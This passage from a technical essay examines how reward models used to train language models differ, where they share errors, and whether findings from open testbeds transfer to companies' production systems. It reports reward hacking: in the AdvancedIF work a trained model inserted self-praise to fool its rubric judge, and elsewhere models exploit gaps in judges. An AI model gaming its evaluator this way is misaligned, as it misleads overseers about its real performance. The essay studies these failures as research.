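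*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for language models. Let V be the variance of the reward scores among a model's own answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to improve either the reward score or true quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), so cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

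To test this, they fine-tuned the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B to follow instructions and treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the preference pairs came from the Pythia model and how many from the UltraFeedback collection. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows three of the five trained models, with all scores on a common scale.

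| Reward | Variance on the model's own answers | Accuracy on its own answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The flattened copy ranked every pair correctly, but it improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models raised the language model's ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

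After one pass, the correlation with the true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. These figures come from very few reward models, and the negative correlation is due in large part to the flattened copy, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Variance also depends on the language model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every language model. Training against it raised its own score the most, but did not raise true quality the most.

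A testbed may therefore strongly prefer longer answers in hand-written pairs, but this preference may have little effect in training because the language model writes answers of similar length. Before predicting what a reward model will do in training, a researcher should sample answers from the language model being trained and measure the reward model's accuracy and variance on them. In the table, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers is 17 points more accurate on the benchmark's answers than on those it would have to score in training.

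Tests of bias fixes have the same weakness. Lamparth and colleagues base their proof about fixed test answers on a mathematical example in which one edited reward model gets identical scores, but the effect of the edit varies depending only on which language model trains against it. The edit can succeed, succeed with side effects, move the bias to another feature, or remove something useful.

They also retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Over all prompts together, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The second measurement matters more because reinforcement learning typically compares answers to the same prompt.

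### Shared pretraining and shared errors

Testbeds that differ only in their fine-tuning seed understate how much reward models can vary, partly because they share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used one of their T5 reward models to pick the best of several answers, then scored that answer with the others. At every size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave it a higher score than those from different runs did, evidently because they shared some of the first model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models, especially between those from different pretraining runs.

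Averaging reward models from five pretraining runs helped a little. On summaries, best-of-N selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original language model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

Even reward models from different pretraining runs shared errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in a particular list format. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models, or with the average of all five, about 50% of the assistant's answers were in that format. Training on summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way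 far from their training data, and that their agreement then looks like confidence. The five pretraining runs shared an architecture and a source of text, so unrelated models might agree less.

When a result holds across a testbed's fine-tuning seeds, it isn't an accident of the seed, but it may not appear with another starting model. Shared errors also make testbeds more useful, because a testbed and a released reward model built from the same pretrained model probably make some of the same mistakes. A mistake found in one is therefore worth looking for in the other.

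### No single type of released reward model

Reward models built from the same starting model can still differ. Nadaf's measurements suggest that two released reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models form their preferences at different depths, and Fein and colleagues found large differences in sycophancy between two others. Because these models differ in several ways at once, Malik and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison: they trained their own reward models on two preference datasets from the same starting models. The table shows the best model for each combination of starting model and dataset. The "focus" questions test whether a reward model can distinguish an on-topic answer from an answer to a slightly different question.

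| Starting model | Preference data | Factuality (%) | Mathematics (%) | Focus (%) | Average of all six domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 75.4 | 63.9 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu | 69.1 | 64.5 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.4 | 64.5 |

The two Llama reward models have nearly the same average, but the one trained on Tülu data is 13 points better at spotting factual errors and the other is 16 points better on focus. A researcher who used one of them as "a typical Llama reward model" could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a researcher who used the other. Each row is the best of several runs, so differences of a point or two may only be a result of picking the best run.

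A testbed can therefore represent reward models made with the same recipe (starting model, dataset and training method), but not released reward models in general. Findings about a relationship may apply to more reward models than findings about a particular preference. For example, reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu favour different texts, but all three groups tend to favour text from models in their own family.

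### What companies report using

Scoring heads are still in use, for example in NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model from 2025, but many companies now combine several kinds of reward. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a Chinese chatbot, lists fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. It describes rules as precise but limited to what a rule can express, and generative reward models as harder to exploit but more variable in their scores.

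Other companies compare each answer with a reference. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), programs check answers in logic and programming, while a reasoning model estimates the probability that an open-ended answer beats a fixed reference. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the shopping company Shopee uses a generative reward model that writes an assessment, then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise. Shopee trained this reward model on preference data from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, then froze it.

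DeepSeek has moved towards chatbots that judge their own answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that supplied its own feedback on open-ended questions by voting over several verdicts. Six votes raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the model to judge and write at the same time, using few human labels. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, says that this method replaces scoring heads on tasks that are hard to check but still requires data built around rubrics, or lists of criteria.

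Most of these companies release the weights of their chatbots, so their methods may not be typical of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose leading models are closed.

### From a scoring head to a written verdict

The simplest generative reward models are close relatives of the usual kind. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give a language model two answers and train it to reply "A" or "B". Let Z_A and Z_B be the logits of the two replies, with A as the better answer. Their training method moves a small share ε of the target probability to the wrong reply, and they show that the loss then equals

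−log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε · (Z_A − Z_B)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with a difference between logits in place of the difference between scores. The second term stops that difference from growing without limit. At the paper's setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the difference is log 9, or about 2.20, which corresponds to 90% confidence. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would have the same effect on average.

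As with a yes-or-no question, this design has a vector *w*, the difference between two rows of the output layer, U[A] − U[B]. Researchers can still split the logit gap into contributions from each component, but *h* now depends on both answers, so the contributions explain the comparison rather than the quality of one answer. To score a single answer, Wang and colleagues compare it with a reference in both orders and average the two probabilities that it wins.

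Scoring heads and generative reward models may generalise differently even when they are trained on the same data. In a preliminary test, the scoring head did better on new pairs from the training collection, while the generative model did better on RewardBench. A finding about how a scoring head performs on unfamiliar answers therefore needs a separate test on a generative model.

The difference is greater when the model writes a critique first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM-27B on Google's Gemma 2 27B. It works in four steps:

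1. The model reads a prompt and one or more answers and writes principles for judging them.
2. It writes a critique based on those principles and gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10.
3. It repeats this several times, with the answers in a different order, and adds up the scores. Eight repetitions give totals between 8 and 80.
4. A second reward model can rate each critique and guide the voting.

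In training, the model received a reward of 1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Training did not use a Bradley–Terry loss.

The score now depends on which critique *c* the model happens to write. Its average is

average score = Σ P(c) · S(c)

where P(c) is the probability of the critique and S(c) is the number it ends with. No single *w* explains this average. At the moment the model writes the number, its hidden state mainly has to reflect a conclusion it has already put into words. A bias may have entered much earlier, in the choice of principles or in the critique.

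The principles alone can change a judge's verdicts considerably. With its weights unchanged, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 59.1% to 68.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it principles that had already led GPT-4o to correct verdicts. They used the right answers to select those principles, so the gain is an optimistic estimate. To find where a bias enters, a researcher could change the answer while holding the principles fixed, then hold the whole critique fixed and see whether the score still changes.

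The reward model that guides the voting outputs a single score, so the tools for studying scoring heads may apply to it. They would help explain which critiques get high scores, but not why a critique rates one answer higher than another.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

With a rubric, a developer writes the weights down. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, has a language model score each criterion from 0 to 4 and rescales this to a number *s* between 0 and 1. The rubric reward is

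R = Σ w_i · s_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the importance of criterion *i*. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the report gets 4, 2 and 0 points, then R = (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. R makes up half of the total reward, and the rest comes from format, citations and the use of search.

These weights are visible, but the judge that produces each *s* is still opaque. A judge that is wrong only about the most important criterion in this example can change the total reward by at most 0.25. A judge that gives higher marks to longer or more confident reports on every criterion can change it by 0.5. The with-and-without tests for reward models still work here, and they are worth running on each criterion as well as on the total.

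Rubrics don't prevent a language model from exploiting its judge. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model trained from Llama 4 Maverick earned a reward only if a judge found that its response met every criterion. In the researchers' early experiments, the model added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" and got rewards it didn't deserve. The researchers added one criterion against self-praise and another against incomplete answers, which they say solved the problem. If Lamparth and colleagues are right, the researchers would also need to check whether the model had found another way to impress the judge.

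*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on language models that predict how a computer environment will respond, combines a rubric with program-based checks in a ratio of nine to one. The checks are meant to tie the reward to something the model can't sway with persuasive text. A program that checks an answer has no hidden states and no pretraining, so most findings from testbeds don't apply to it.

The result on score variance does apply, even to a reward that can only be 0 or 1. If a language model succeeds with probability *p*, the variance is p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.05 when it succeeds 95% of the time. Shopee's comparison with a reference answer and the all-or-nothing rubric will therefore both give a weaker signal when the language model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

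| Kind of reward | What no longer applies | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | Nothing, if the researcher has the weights | Everything, depending on the starting model, data and size |
| One-word verdict on two answers | A separate score for each answer | Contributions along *w*, tests of features and answer order |
| Critique, then a number | A single *w* for the whole score | With-and-without tests averaged over many critiques, automatic bias search |
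| Rubric with a language model as judge | A learned *w* that combines the criteria | The same tests for each criterion, exploitation of the judge |
| Automatic check | Hidden states, inherited values | The need for variance, exploitation of gaps in the check |

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

The case for transfer rests on what testbeds and production reward models have in common. Shopee and NVIDIA both built their reward models on openly available Qwen models. Shopee's has only 8 billion parameters, so a university group could build a testbed on the same starting model. Reward models also inherit abilities, not only values, from their starting models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen were especially good at judging mathematics, which Qwen's chatbots are also especially good at doing.

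The losses are similar too. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports training its generative reward model on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like the one for scoring heads, and *GRAM* explains algebraically why such a loss makes sense for a model that answers in words. The failures also look alike. A T5 reward model from 2023 encouraged lists, and a 2025 judge rewarded self-praise. The two models have little in common technically, but in both cases training amplified a feature that earned reward without improving the answers.

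The first reason to doubt that open reward models represent the ones companies use is that they may differ in size and training data. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, the gap in values between Llama and Gemma narrowed as the number of preference pairs approached 100,000, and companies can train on far more. Nobody outside a company can check whether a particular inherited preference remains in its reward model. Larger models are also more accurate, though the difference can be modest. Malik and colleagues' best reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 76.1 on their benchmark, compared with 72.8 for their best one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

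Changes in design are harder to allow for. A testbed is usually a separate, frozen model, whereas in DeepSeek-V4 the judge and the writer are the same model and learn together. Such a judge comes from exactly the right lineage, which should help by Malik and colleagues' results, but it may also share the writer's blind spots. DeepSeek then adds another step between the rewards and the finished chatbot. It trains more than ten specialist models and teaches a single model to imitate them by minimising

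Σ w_i · KL(new model ‖ specialist i)

The best new model's implicit reward is the weighted average of the specialists' rewards if the weights add up to 1 and every specialist is the exact result of penalised training from the same starting model with the same penalty. In practice, different specialists matter for different tasks, so the log-ratio between the finished chatbot and its pretrained version would blend many rewards, and a researcher couldn't attribute a preference to any one of them.

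On this evidence, findings about training are the most likely to apply to production systems. For example, low reward variance slows learning, and language models exploit their judge's errors, across several very different kinds of reward. Findings about a specific bias are plausible hypotheses about a company's model when it was built from the same starting model and similar data. Findings about which layer or component produces a score are the least likely to transfer, since they already vary between released models and may have no counterpart in a judge that reasons in words.

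Without releasing any weights, AI companies could partly settle how well open reward models represent their own. They could run their reward models on a public set of answer pairs that differ in one feature, such as length or agreement with the user, and publish the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers each version. Researchers could easily compute the same percentages for a testbed reward model, and the comparison works equally well for models that use scoring heads, critiques or rubrics.
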